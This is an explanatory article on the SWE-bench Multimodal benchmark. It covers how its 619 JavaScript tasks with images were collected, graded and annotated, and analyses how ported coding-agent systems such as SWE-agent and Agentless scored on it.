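# SWE-bench Multimodal: testing coding agents on JavaScript issues with images

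## How a SWE-bench task works, and why a visual version was made

SWE-bench Multimodal is a benchmark that tests how well AI systems repair software and marks their answers automatically. It is a fixed set of 619 real bug reports and feature requests from 17 JavaScript projects with visual output, such as web page components, charts, maps and diagrams. Each problem includes at least one image or video, either in the report or in the tests. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, a team led from Stanford and Princeton, released it in October 2024 and presented it at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. It extends SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark that uses only Python projects and consists almost entirely of text, and keeps the same task format and marking rule.

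### From a bug report to a task

Many open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, a website where people can read the code, report problems with it and propose changes. A report is called an *issue*. It has a title, a description and a thread of comments, and it may describe a bug or request a feature. Someone who wants to fix the problem edits a copy of the code and submits the edits as a *pull request*. If the project's maintainers accept the edits, they merge them into the main code. A good pull request usually includes tests with the fix. A *unit test* is a short piece of code that runs one part of the program on a known input and checks the output. Developers run it again after later changes, so it also catches a bug that comes back.

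*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected merged pull requests that resolved at least one issue and changed the project's test files, because these provide most of what a benchmark needs, namely an issue, a fix and tests for the fix. A script splits each pull request into tests, which are the changes to files with "test" or a similar word in their path, and a reference solution, which is all the other changes. The starting point is the code from just before the pull request. The problem statement consists of the issue's title and description, plus any comments made before the first commit in the pull request, since later comments could give the answer away.

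An agent system (a language model together with the software that gives it tools, files and a procedure) receives the problem statement and the whole codebase. It does not receive the reference solution or the new tests, and it is not told which files to change. In the part of SWE-bench Multimodal reserved for final scores, the median issue is 105 words long, the median codebase has about 1,800 files, and the median reference solution edits 27 lines in two files. The system returns a patch, which is a text file listing the lines to remove and add. It can produce the patch by any method. Some systems paste a few retrieved files into a single request to a model, and others let the model open files and run commands over many steps.

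### Grading a patch

Before an AI system attempts a task, the benchmark's makers run the tests on the old code, then again with the reference solution applied. Tests that fail the first time and pass the second are called *fail-to-pass* tests and detect the bug. Those that pass both times are called *pass-to-pass* tests and check that existing behavior still works. Jimenez and colleagues excluded candidates that had no fail-to-pass test, as well as those whose tests call a function introduced by the reference solution, because nobody could infer the function's name from the issue.

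To grade a patch, the test harness (the software that automates all this) restores the old code, installs the project, adds the tests, applies the patch and runs the tests. If the patch does not apply, the harness tries to repair its formatting and applies it again; a second failure scores zero. A test that is missing from the results counts as a failure. The task is resolved only if every fail-to-pass test and every pass-to-pass test passes. The benchmark's score is the resolved rate:

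resolved rate = 100 × (number of tasks resolved) ÷ (number of tasks attempted in the full set)

On the 517 tasks that SWE-bench Multimodal reserves for final scores, each task is worth about 0.19 percentage points, and a nearly correct patch is worth nothing. Jimenez and colleagues did give names to the ways in which a patch can fall short:

| | All pass-to-pass tests pass | Some pass-to-pass tests fail |
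|---|---|---|
| **All fail-to-pass tests pass** | Resolved | Breaking Resolved |
| **Some fail-to-pass tests pass** | Partially Resolved | Work in Progress |
| **No fail-to-pass test passes** | No-Op | Regression |

Most of the unsuccessful patches from the 2023 models fell in the bottom row, meaning they applied cleanly but fixed nothing. Of these patches, 60% to 70% also broke nothing.

Pass-to-pass tests protect some tasks much better than others. The median task in the original SWE-bench has 51 of them, against five in SWE-bench Multimodal's final-score set. In seven of the 17 JavaScript projects the median is zero, so for at least half of the tasks there, no separate test would catch a patch that fixes the bug but breaks something else. Yang and colleagues attribute this to their test setup. For most projects the harness runs only particular test files, usually the ones the pull request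 changed. For highlight.js, where the harness runs the whole suite, the median is 1,641. The zeros somewhat overstate the problem because some projects log one result per file, so a single fail-to-pass entry can cover many older checks.

### An example: PrismJS 3442

Prism is a JavaScript library that colors source code on web pages. It splits the code into labeled pieces called tokens, such as strings, function names and punctuation, and a theme gives each label a color. A labeling rule can contain other rules. In an example from Prism's documentation, the rule for web addresses in CSS contains a second rule that labels the brackets as punctuation. The number 3442 identifies the pull request that contained the fix.

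A user running the latest version of Prism in a browser, without plugins, reported that "quotes are highlighted as punctuation inside HTML attributes". The user's example is one line of HTML, a chart tag whose `data` attribute holds a small table, `[["Month", "Days"], ["Jan", 31]]`. Single quotation marks enclose the attribute's value, and the double quotation marks inside it are part of the data. The user added that the maintainers might consider this a feature.

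It is hard to tell from the text alone which quotation marks look wrong, or what color "punctuation" is. The screenshot shows that the double quotation marks around Month, Days and Jan are gray, the color of punctuation, when they should not be. Yang and colleagues use this task as their example of one where the image is necessary, though they concede that an experienced maintainer could make an educated guess or reproduce the bug. I think that concession considerably weakens the example as a test of vision, because the report includes the line of HTML that triggers the problem, and an agent that ran Prism on it could read the wrong labels in the output.

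Prism is one of the 12 projects in the final-score set. For tasks from these projects, the SWE-bench dataset leaves out the reference solution, the tests and the list of images. Developers have to submit their patches through sb-cli, the SWE-bench team's submission tool. The harness would then return Prism to its state before pull request 3442, add the hidden tests and apply the patch. The median Prism task has one fail-to-pass test and nine pass-to-pass tests. In this task, the fail-to-pass test presumably runs Prism on an attribute with quotation marks inside its value and checks the labels.

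A patch that stopped Prism from labeling any quotation mark in an attribute as punctuation would fix the inner marks, but the outer ones, which really are punctuation, would lose their label. If an older test covers an ordinary attribute such as `class="menu"`, that test would fail and the task would count as unresolved. A patch that separates the outer marks from the inner ones would pass, whether or not it resembles the developers' code. In a task like this, the picture helps the system understand the problem, but the tests check code and never inspect the colors. Only 69 of the 619 tasks, all from Chart.js and the mapping library OpenLayers, involve comparing rendered images pixel by pixel.

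### Why the authors wanted images and another language

In the first SWE-bench experiments, the best model was Anthropic's Claude 2, which resolved 1.96% of the 2,294 tasks. Yang and colleagues report that in the year after October 2023, the best score rose from 3% to 43% on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 more self-contained tasks that is cheaper to run. The 3% matches Claude 2's result when a simple keyword search chose the files, so the rise reflects improvements in the software around the models as well as in the models themselves. Lite is also easier than the full set. Annotators estimated that 94% of a sample of its tasks would take an experienced developer less than an hour, compared with 78% for SWE-bench as a whole.

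SWE-bench could not show whether the progress would carry over to other kinds of software, for two reasons. First, all 12 of its projects are Python packages with a similar structure, and every reference solution edits only Python files, so a system could score well by relying on Python's conventions. JavaScript, the main language of interactive web pages, allows a wider mix of programming styles, and fixing an issue often means also editing the HTML and CSS files that define a page's content and appearance.

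The other gap is visual, since Yang and colleagues found images in only 5.6% of SWE-bench tasks, and nobody had established whether those images mattered. Jimenez and colleagues had earlier put the share at 2%, and neither paper explains the difference. The images cluster in a few projects, notably the plotting library matplotlib, where 32% of tasks have one. Jimenez and colleagues had suggested that such tasks might need a multimodal model, which accepts images as well as text, or an external image-processing tool.

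User-facing JavaScript projects address both gaps at once, but this makes a low score harder to interpret. If a system does well on SWE-bench and badly on SWE-bench Multimodal, the cause may be the language, the images, or the size of the fixes. The reference solution changes a single file in 83% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 40% of SWE-bench Multimodal tasks. Running the same system without the images helps to separate these explanations.

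### The SWE-bench family

Several other benchmarks use the same format. SWE-bench Verified, made with OpenAI, contains 500 of the original tasks that human annotators judged to be solvable, with clear descriptions and correct tests. OpenAI stopped using it in 2026. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks from 42 projects in nine languages, none of them Python. SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, has longer and harder tasks.

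ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, built a separate benchmark to address the language gap. *Multi-SWE-bench* contains 2,132 tasks in eight programming languages, and 68 expert annotators helped curate them. ByteDance found that models that did well on Python issues had limited success in other languages.

| Benchmark | Year | Maker | Tasks | Languages | Images required | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
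| SWE-bench | 2023 | Jimenez and colleagues | 2,294 | Python | No | Test models on real issues |
| Lite | 2024 | SWE-bench team | 300 | Python | No | Cheaper evaluation |
| Verified | 2024 | SWE-bench team and OpenAI | 500 | Python | No | Clear, solvable tasks |
| Multimodal | 2024 | Yang and colleagues | 619 | Mainly JavaScript and TypeScript | Yes | Visual, user-facing software |
| Multilingual | 2025 | SWE-bench team | 300 | Nine, without Python | No | Other languages |
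| Pro | 2025 | Scale AI | 1,865 | Python, Go, JavaScript, TypeScript | No | Longer, harder tasks |
| Multi-SWE-bench | 2025 | ByteDance | 2,132 | Eight, with Python | No | Comparison across languages |

Of the 619 Multimodal tasks, 517 are for final scores and 102 are for development, though the SWE-bench leaderboard now lists the benchmark's size as 480.

Multilingual and Multi-SWE-bench come closest to isolating the effect of language, because they change the language without requiring images. Multi-SWE-bench includes Python, so a system's Python and JavaScript results can come from the same benchmark. Multimodal is the only benchmark in the table that requires images, and none combines images with Python. Multilingual's 43 JavaScript and TypeScript tasks offer a rough baseline for JavaScript without images, but each task moves the score on them by more than two percentage points.

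## How the 619 tasks were collected and checked

Yang and colleagues kept the SWE-bench method of mining merged pull requests. They added a filter for images, a way to run JavaScript projects, and two rounds of checks on the results. Fewer than one pull request in 200 became a task, compared with about one in 39 for the original SWE-bench. The original started from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 Python projects, according to *SWT-Bench* (2024), a test-writing benchmark built on the same data.

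| Step | Number left | Share of previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Collect pull requests from 17 projects | about 135,000 | – |
| Keep those with an issue, and an image or video in the issue or tests | 1,478 | 1.1% |
| Keep those that install and whose tests run | 679 | 46% |
| Remove unstable tests | 643 | 95% |
| Remove tasks that people judged impossible | 619 | 96% |

### From pull requests to working tasks

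The team searched GitHub for JavaScript projects with at least 500 pull requests and 5,000 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity). These thresholds favor large, established projects. From the results, the team picked by hand 17 projects whose output is visual. At least 70% of the source code in each is JavaScript or TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with declared data types. Almost half of the pull requests came from Calypso, the interface of WordPress.com, but only 37 of the final tasks did.

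Next, the team kept pull requests that were tied to at least one issue and had a working link to an image or video in the issue text or the test changes. This filter selects for how people report problems as well as for what the problems are. It usually removes a layout bug described only in words but keeps a crash reported with a screenshot of the error message. It also admits tasks that give the agent no picture. Only 557 of the 619 tasks have an image in the issue, and most or all of the other 62 must qualify through their tests, which the agent never sees. OpenLayers, for instance, has 79 tasks but only about 50 issue images.

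Getting the projects to run eliminated more than half of the remaining candidates. SWE-bench runs each task in a container, a sealed environment with its own software. These containers did not support JavaScript, so Yang and colleagues added Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, and Chrome, which displays the pages. For each project, they read the contributor guidelines and wrote scripts to install the code and run the tests. This took about ten hours of manual work per project, because the guidelines left out obstacles that the team could find only by trial and error. The scripts also had to work on many old versions of each project, since the tasks date from 2017 to 2024.

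The team aimed only to get most of each project's candidates running, and success varied widely. The scripts worked for 14 of 16 candidates from marked, a library that converts Markdown text to web pages, but for only 33 of 200 from Chart.js. Which tasks remained therefore depended partly on which candidates could still be installed.

### Removing unstable tests

Developers call a test *flaky* if it can pass on one run and fail on the next with the same code. Flaky tests are a serious problem for a benchmark because one random failure causes a task to be counted as unresolved even when the patch is correct. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found flaky tests in 34 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite.

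Hashemi, Tahir and Rasheed (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in JavaScript*, examined 452 code changes in large JavaScript projects and found that timing and concurrency were the most common cause of flaky tests. For example, a test may check a result before the operation that produces it has finished. The other main causes were differences between operating systems and unreliable network connections.

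Yang and colleagues ran each candidate's tests repeatedly and looked for any change in which tests appeared or which ones passed. They report ten runs in the main text and five in the appendix. The difference matters because a test that fails at random 5% of the time has a 60% chance of passing all ten runs and a 77% chance of passing all five.

Some flaky tests got through, or at least became flaky on other machines. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a technical report on the model) lists ten pass-to-pass tests from the development split that failed at random on Anthropic's computers and were unrelated to the fix. All ten belong to four tasks from react-pdf, a library for creating PDF files. Anthropic stopped counting those tests and dropped a fifth react-pdf task that did not work in its setup.

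Finally, the authors read every remaining task and removed those that looked impossible even with the images. They report removing 24, but their project-by-project counts show only 15 removals, 11 of them from Next, a set of web components made by Alibaba. The same counts leave 634 tasks after the stability check instead of the reported 643, so the authors may have swapped two digits, but both sets of figures give a final count of 619.

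### Saving the images and example code

Links in old issues often stop working, so Yang and colleagues downloaded the images, videos and code that the issues link to. The original SWE-bench did not do this.

Copying the code was harder than copying the images. About 17% of tasks link to an online editor such as CodeSandbox, JSFiddle or CodePen, where users can write and share small web pages. These editors usually have separate panes for HTML, CSS and JavaScript, and a menu for adding outside libraries. They also repair the page automatically, for example by inserting missing tags, so a plain copy of the three panes might not run. The team extracted the contents with scripts, with browser automation or by hand, then made the same repairs so that the saved page would work immediately.

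Like the line of HTML in the Prism issue, this saved code can let an agent reproduce a bug without the picture.

### What the issues contain

To classify the images, the authors looked at a random sample of 50, drew up eight categories, and labeled the full set of 862 issue images by hand:

| Type of image | Number | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|
| Website screenshot | 401 | Carbon, Lighthouse, Calypso |
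| Code screenshot | 194 | highlight.js, Prism |
| Diagram | 107 | bpmn-js, Carbon |
| Error message | 54 | Carbon |
| Art or photograph | 38 | p5.js, Quarto |
| Map | 35 | OpenLayers |
| Chart or plot | 28 | Chart.js |
| Other | 2 | – |

The categories add up to 859, three short of the total. Most of the specialized types come from one or two projects, so it is hard to separate skill at reading a type of image from skill at working in a particular codebase. An agent could fail on diagrams because of the diagrams themselves or because of the structure of bpmn-js, an editor for business-process diagrams.

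Several pictures appear in 221 tasks, and videos appear in 70. In 43 bpmn-js tasks, an animated image shows an action such as dragging a shape or zooming, which a still picture would not capture. Another 67 tasks, from IBM's design system Carbon, pair a picture of the actual result with one of the expected result. An agent could find the bug by comparing the two, but resolving the task does not show that it did. *SWE-PolyVision* (2026) makes this criticism of existing multimodal coding benchmarks and offers 92 tasks, all with multiple images, to test whether agents use the differences and correspondences between them.

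In 55 of the 619 tasks, the issue's text or images include a language other than English, most often Mandarin Chinese.

In 174 tasks (28%), the reference solution changes at least two types of code file. The most common combination is JavaScript with SCSS, a style sheet language, in 52 tasks. The 28% somewhat overstates how often a fix crosses languages, because the authors count `.js`, `.jsx` and `.ts` as different types although all three hold JavaScript or its close relative TypeScript. Without the 34 tasks that combine only `.js` with one of the other two, the share is about 23%.

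### Tests that compare screenshots

The visual tests in 69 Chart.js and OpenLayers tasks draw a chart or map in a browser, take a screenshot and compare it pixel by pixel with a stored reference image. These tasks have 273 reference images in total. Chart.js has only 24 tasks, all in the development split, so at least 45 of the 69 are OpenLayers tasks in the test split.

An exact comparison would reject many correct pictures, because browsers differ in how they blend neighboring colors to smooth the edges of lines and letters, a technique called anti-aliasing. Comparison libraries therefore allow some tolerance. *pixelmatch*, a popular library that Yang and colleagues mention, detects anti-aliased pixels, measures color differences according to how people perceive them, and returns the number of pixels that differ by more than a chosen threshold. The example in its documentation sets the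 threshold to 0.1, on a scale where 0 is the strictest. A project can then decide how many differing pixels to accept. Developers can also limit the comparison to one part of a page to avoid false alarms from changing content such as timestamps or advertisements.

These tests can catch a misplaced label or missing line that a test of the underlying numbers would miss. They can also be stricter than the issue requires. If a user asks for labels to stop overlapping, there may be several good ways to move them, but the reference image shows only the one the developers chose.

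### Did the tasks really need images?

The authors asked two questions about the images. The first was "Can you assess if this image can be faithfully represented with text?" An annotator could answer yes only if the image contained nothing but text, mostly in one color, with no visual pattern that might help solve the problem. The answer was no for 691 of the 862 images (80%).

This standard is so strict that a screenshot of colored code fails it, even if one sentence could explain which word has the wrong color. The authors had considered asking whether an image could be described in words, but annotators often disagreed in a small trial. The 80% figure therefore means that copying out the text would lose something, though a written description might still be useful.

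The second question was whether it is "feasible to solve a task instance without its associated image(s)". Annotators read the issue, decided whether the task was solvable, then looked at the images and decided again. They labeled the images necessary if the answer changed from no to yes, and unnecessary if it was yes both times. If it was no both times, they removed the task. They judged the images necessary in 465 tasks, which is 83.5% of the 557 tasks with images in the issue and 75% of all 619.

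The annotators were the paper's authors, and they could consult the reference solution and the tests while deciding. Knowing the fix might make a vague issue seem clearer than it is and the image seem less important. But the authors had designed the benchmark around images and had an interest in finding that they mattered. The paper does not report how often annotators agreed on this question.

Annotators were also more likely to call an image unnecessary if the issue included code that reproduced the bug. They found no unnecessary images in bpmn-js or Google's page-auditing tool Lighthouse, which they attributed to project guidelines that ask users for screenshots. Some images labeled necessary were not strictly needed, since agents later solved a few of the tasks with the images removed.

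A controlled comparison would be more convincing than a judgment made by reading. *MM-IssueLoc* (Zhan and colleagues, 2026) takes that approach for the narrower task of finding the code that needs to change. The benchmark treats visual evidence as a variable, so researchers can test whether a system finds the right code because of the images or from the text alone.

### How hard the tasks are

For difficulty, three annotators each estimated how long 100 sampled tasks would take an experienced JavaScript developer. They assumed that the developer was new to the project but had spent a couple of hours getting to know it, and they did not count time spent writing tests. The final label was the majority choice. The categories came from an earlier study of SWE-bench, which allows a rough comparison:

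| | Under 15 minutes | 15 minutes to 1 hour | 1 to 4 hours | Over 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 13% | 43% | 38% | 6% |
| SWE-bench | 24.5% | 53.3% | 19.4% | 2.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.8% | 52.2% | 8.4% | 0.6% |

By these estimates, 44% of the Multimodal tasks take more than an hour, compared with 9% in Verified. Sampling error on 100 tasks is about ten percentage points either way, far too little to explain the gap. The three annotators agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.78 (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect). But a different group labeled the older benchmarks and might have had different standards.

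The time estimates also partly reflect patch size. Annotators saw the reference solution and said its length was one of their strongest clues. Of the 13 tasks in the shortest category, 12 had solutions of ten changed lines or fewer, while all six tasks in the longest category had solutions of at least 186 changed lines. A developer who had not seen the solution could spend hours looking for a three-line fix, and the annotators acknowledged that some small changes take a long time because they require so much context.

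### The two splits

Yang and colleagues divided the tasks by project into a development split and a test split, so no project appears in both. They had noticed that people often tuned their systems on SWE-bench's test tasks, and they wanted developers to use separate tasks until their systems were final. They made the development split about one-fifth the size of the test split and chose its projects so that each had a counterpart in the test split with a similar purpose. For instance, the drawing library p5.js and the Scratch editor both serve people who are learning to program.

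| Project | Purpose | Tasks | Median pass-to-pass tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Test split** | | **517** | **5** |
| Carbon | IBM's design system | 134 | 33 |
| OpenLayers | Interactive maps | 79 | 0 |
| bpmn-js | Business-process diagrams | 54 | 0 |
| Lighthouse | Web page audits | 54 | 1 |
| highlight.js | Code coloring | 39 | 1,641 |
| Next | Alibaba's web components | 39 | 25 |
| Prism | Code coloring | 38 | 9 |
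| Quarto | Scientific publishing | 24 | 434 |
| Grommet | Web components | 21 | 77 |
| Prettier | Code formatting | 13 | 0 |
| ESLint | Finding errors in code | 11 | 0 |
| Scratch editor | Visual programming | 11 | 0 |
| **Development split** | | **102** | **7** |
| Calypso | WordPress.com interface | 37 | 11 |
| Chart.js | Charts | 24 | 0 |
| p5.js | Drawing and animation | 16 | 2,373 |
| marked | Markdown conversion | 14 | 0 |
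| react-pdf | PDF files | 11 | 210 |

The development tasks have smaller codebases than the test tasks, with a median of 228,000 lines compared with 549,000, and their issues are somewhat longer.

Carbon supplies 26% of the test split, and Carbon and OpenLayers together supply 41%. A system that solved no Carbon tasks would score at most 74%, while failing every ESLint task would lower its maximum score by only two points. The resolved rate therefore mostly reflects performance on a few large projects and is a poor estimate of how a system would do on a typical project.

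Pass-to-pass tests are scarce in some of the large projects too. Six projects in the test split have a median of zero or one such test per task, and together they contain 43% of the split's tasks.

The paper gives the benchmark's total as 617 tasks in some places and 619 in others, and the size of the development split as 100 or 102. The project counts support the larger numbers. The version that Jimenez and colleagues host on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, has 612 rows.

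## Why agent systems built for Python did badly

Yang and colleagues took four of the best open-source systems from SWE-bench's 2024 leaderboard and tried to run them on SWE-bench Multimodal. They gave up on two, AutoCodeRover and Moatless. Agentless ran only after they rewrote part of it, and then solved 3% to 6% of the tasks. SWE-agent, which many of the same researchers had built, solved 9% to 12%.

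### Pipelines and free-roaming agents

AutoCodeRover, Moatless and Agentless are pipelines. Their designers fixed the main stages in advance, starting with localization (finding the files and functions that must change) and then moving on to repair. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, describe five steps:

1. The software lists the project's files and folders as an indented tree. The model reads the tree and the issue, then names the files most likely to need changes. A search for code similar to the issue text adds further candidates.
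2. The software reduces each chosen file to a skeleton, which contains little more than the first lines of its classes and functions. The model picks the relevant ones.
3. The model reads the full code of those parts and picks the places to edit.
4. The model writes up to 40 candidate patches, each of which replaces a short stretch of code.
5. The software uses tests to discard weak candidates and submits the most common of those left. Before counting, it rewrites every candidate in a standard layout, so that two patches differing only in spacing or comments count as the same.

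Steps 2 and 5 rely on `ast`, a built-in Python module that turns Python code into a syntax tree with a labeled node for each class, function and statement. Agentless uses the tree to record where each class and function begins and ends. This works well in Python. On SWE-bench Lite, the model kept the right locations in 58% of tasks when it used skeletons, compared with 54% when it read whole files. Skeletons also cut the cost of the step from $0.15 to $0.02 per task.

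The other two pipelines depend on syntax trees even more. AutoCodeRover gives the model search commands, such as "find this method in this class", which it can use repeatedly before writing a patch. Moatless merges the trees of all the files into one index that the model searches.

SWE-agent (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) lets a model choose each step instead of following fixed stages. The model works in a Linux shell, where it writes a short thought and one command, then reads the output before deciding what to do next. Besides the usual Linux commands, it can search for file names or text, view a file 100 lines at a time, and replace a range of lines. After each edit to a Python file, a program called a linter checks the code for basic errors. If it finds one, SWE-agent undoes the edit and shows the model the error. With these additions, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18% of SWE-bench Lite, compared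 with 11% using a plain shell. Apart from the scripts that install each project, the linter is the main part of SWE-agent that works only for Python.

### What porting took

Agentless parses code with Python's `ast` module, which cannot read JavaScript, and the unmodified system solved none of the development tasks. Yang and colleagues replaced `ast` with Tree-sitter, a parsing library that supports many languages. The score stayed at 0% because the localization code still depended on the structure of Python's syntax trees. They then spent 15 hours writing a JavaScript parser that fitted Agentless's logic.

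The researchers also replaced the Python examples in the prompts and gave the models full file paths instead of an indented tree, because the models otherwise tended to invent paths. The resulting system, Agentless JS, still has trouble with projects that mix languages, because this kind of pipeline needs a separate parser for every type of file a fix might touch.

AutoCodeRover's search commands were too closely tied to `ast`, and some of its tools relied on knowledge of the particular projects in SWE-bench. Replacing them all would have produced a different system. For Moatless, the team started from its author's unfinished JavaScript support, but the index still missed common ways of writing JavaScript. A fifth system, Aider, already used Tree-sitter, but its syntax checker kept rejecting valid code because JavaScript's syntax differs between versions, so the team left it out too.

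A task from Grommet shows how a Python-shaped pipeline can fail even after porting. In task 6749 the bug is in a component called `Tab`. A Python programmer would normally create such a component with the keyword `class` or `def`, which makes it easy for a parser to find. Grommet's developers wrote it as an *arrow function*, a JavaScript form in which the programmer writes a function without a name and stores it in a variable. A simplified version looks like this:

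`const Tab = (props) => { ... }`

Yang and colleagues had added extra parsing for arrow functions, but the localization step still did not recognize `Tab` as a component. In the repair step, the model therefore wrote a new `Tab` in a different style, whereas the developers had made a small change to the existing one. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the raw code, it correctly named `Tab` as the source of the bug, so the pipeline had kept the model from finding it earlier.

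### The scores

Yang and colleagues tested three versions of SWE-agent. Base is the original design with support for images and JavaScript projects. JS adds a JavaScript linter, and M adds a web browser and screenshots to that. As a simple baseline they used *retrieval*, in which a keyword search picks files and the model writes a patch in a single reply. These are the results on the 517 tasks of the test split, with the average cost per task:

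| System | GPT-4o | Cost | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent M | 12.2% | $2.94 | 11.4% | $3.11 |
| SWE-agent JS | 9.2% | $0.99 | 12.0% | $3.11 |
| SWE-agent Base | 12.0% | $2.07 | 12.2% | $1.52 |
| Agentless JS | 3.1% | $0.38 | 6.2% | $0.42 |
| Retrieval | 6.0% | $0.17 | 5.0% | $0.15 |

SWE-agent Base did as well as the versions with JavaScript and browser tools, which supports the paper's argument that a general design generalizes better than a specialized one. But the SWE-agent runs cost between $11 and $27 per solved task (cost divided by success rate), compared with about $3 for retrieval with GPT-4o and $7 for Agentless JS with Claude.

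To see whether localization was to blame, the authors compared the files each system edited with those in the reference solution, using the F1 score:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

Here P is the share of the files the system edited that the reference solution also edits, and R is the share of the reference solution's files that the system edited. If the reference solution edits two files and a system edits one of them and one wrong file, the system scores 0.5. With Claude on the development split, SWE-agent scored 0.367 and Agentless JS scored 0.142.

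Agentless JS usually edited the wrong files, but the parser may not be the only cause. In the procedure that Xia and colleagues describe, the model chooses files mainly by name, before it receives their skeletons. Some errors probably happened at that stage. Others could have happened later, if the model chose the right file but the parser found nothing in it to edit.

### How far the scores fell from Python

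The same systems had done much better on Python, but the size of the drop depends on which Python benchmark is the reference point:

| System and model | Full SWE-bench | Lite | Verified | Multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless, GPT-4o | 16% | 27.3% | 33.2% | 3.1% |
| SWE-agent, GPT-4o | 12.5%* | 18.3% | 23.2% | 12.0% |
| SWE-agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | – | 23.0% | 33.6% | 12.2% |
| Retrieval, GPT-4o | 1.3%* | 2.7%* | – | 6.0% |

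\* With GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier model. On Lite, SWE-agent scored almost the same with either model.

Agentless's scores on the full set and Verified come from OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Its Lite score is the mid-2024 leaderboard result listed in *UTBoost* (2025), a re-evaluation of coding agents on SWE-bench. A later version of Agentless, which also wrote tests to reproduce each bug, reached 32% on Lite. SWE-agent's Multimodal scores are for its Base version, which is closest to the system tested on Python.

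With GPT-4o, Agentless scored nine points higher than SWE-agent on SWE-bench Lite but nine points lower on Multimodal. From Lite to Multimodal, Agentless's score fell by almost 90% and SWE-agent's by about a third. But Lite and Verified are easier than the full SWE-bench, which is a closer match for Multimodal, although its fixes are smaller than Multimodal's.

Compared with results on the full SWE-bench set, Agentless's score on Multimodal was still four-fifths lower, but SWE-agent's was almost the same and retrieval's was higher. A newer model and the addition of images may explain part of that increase. Yang and colleagues' claim that existing systems do significantly worse on Multimodal than on SWE-bench is clearly true of Agentless, but it is true of SWE-agent only in comparison with the easier SWE-bench subsets.

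### Two projects decide the ranking

Yang and colleagues also give GPT-4o's resolved rate for each project. Converting those percentages back into tasks shows where SWE-agent's lead came from:

| Tasks solved with GPT-4o | SWE-agent M | Agentless JS | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLayers (79 tasks) | 41 | 3 | 24 |
| bpmn-js (54 tasks) | 15 | 6 | 7 |
| The other ten projects (384 tasks) | 7 | 7 | 1 |
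| **All (517 tasks)** | **63** | **16** | **32** |

Nearly two-thirds of SWE-agent M's successes are in OpenLayers. Without that project, its resolved rate is 5.0%, compared with 3.0% for Agentless JS and 1.8% for retrieval. The two agent systems then differ by nine tasks out of 438, which could easily be due to chance. If bpmn-js is also excluded, each solves seven tasks, or 1.8%. In Carbon, the largest project, SWE-agent M solved two of 134 tasks and Agentless JS solved one.

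Agentless JS solved none of the 21 Grommet tasks, and the `Tab` example shows how it failed on one of them. SWE-agent M, using the same model, also solved none of the 21, even though it was free to explore.

The paper does not explain the OpenLayers result. Retrieval solved 30% of those tasks in a single reply, so they may be unusually easy, or their tests may be lenient, since the median task has one fail-to-pass test and no pass-to-pass tests. It is therefore odd that Agentless JS solved only three, an eighth as many as retrieval. A fault in the port that affected OpenLayers in particular would explain this better than a general weakness of pipelines. However, the breakdown covers only GPT-4o, and Agentless JS solved twice as many tasks overall with Claude as with GPT-4o.

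### Was the comparison fair?

Five of SWE-agent's seven authors also worked on SWE-bench Multimodal, including both papers' lead authors. They knew their own system best, entered three versions of it, and tuned it on 50 development tasks. On those tasks, showing the model the last five command outputs in full worked better than showing the last nine, by 4 to 14 percentage points in all six combinations of version and model. They tuned retrieval in a similar way but describe no such tuning for Agentless JS.

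Agentless JS also lacks two filters from the original, which discarded candidate patches that had syntax errors or failed existing tests. Yang and colleagues removed the syntax check because, as with Aider, it rejected valid JavaScript. They removed the test filter because they wanted a fully automated system and considered this check manual. This reason is weak, since the version that Xia and colleagues describe runs the tests automatically.

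The missing test filter probably made little difference. On SWE-bench Lite, Agentless solved 25.7% of tasks when it chose patches by majority vote alone and 27.0% when it also ran the existing tests. Neither voting nor testing can select a correct patch if all the candidates edit the wrong file.

The team also seems to have made a good-faith effort to port Agentless. They spent 15 hours on the parser and revised the prompts on the advice of one of the system's authors. Steven Xia, the lead author of Agentless, also answered their questions about the port.

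*Multi-SWE-bench* provides a separate test, because ByteDance ported both systems to other languages and ran them on tasks that do not require images:

| System and model | Python | TypeScript | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless, GPT-4o | 36.2% | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| SWE-agent, GPT-4o | 18.8% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Agentless, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42.4% | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| SWE-agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.8% | 8.0% | 4.2% |

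Both systems did very badly outside Python, and which one did better depended on the model. SWE-agent also struggled in Java, solving six of 91 tasks with GPT-4o in *SWE-bench-java* (2024), although that team said they had set it up hastily.

Yang and colleagues concluded that systems that work across languages will "emphasize interaction, not problem solving". The porting work supports a narrower claim, that a pipeline built around one language's parser is hard to adapt to other languages. The scores do not show that pipelines are inherently worse. By 2025, Agentless-Lite, a simplified relative of Agentless, was among the leading open-source systems on the Multimodal leaderboard, and *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers* (2025) used it as a baseline.

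### Images or language?

To measure the effect of the images, Yang and colleagues ran two systems on the development split with and without them:

| System and model | With images | Without images |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent JS, GPT-4o | 11.0% | 8.0% |
| SWE-agent JS, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0% | 13.0% |
| Retrieval, GPT-4o | 10.0% | 8.0% |
| Retrieval, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1% | 11.2% |

The images helped in all four comparisons, but each time by only two or three of the roughly 100 tasks in the development split. The retrieval figures are averages of five runs, and scores with images varied between runs by about as much as the images added. When the researchers gave Claude less code to read, retrieval did slightly worse with the images than without.

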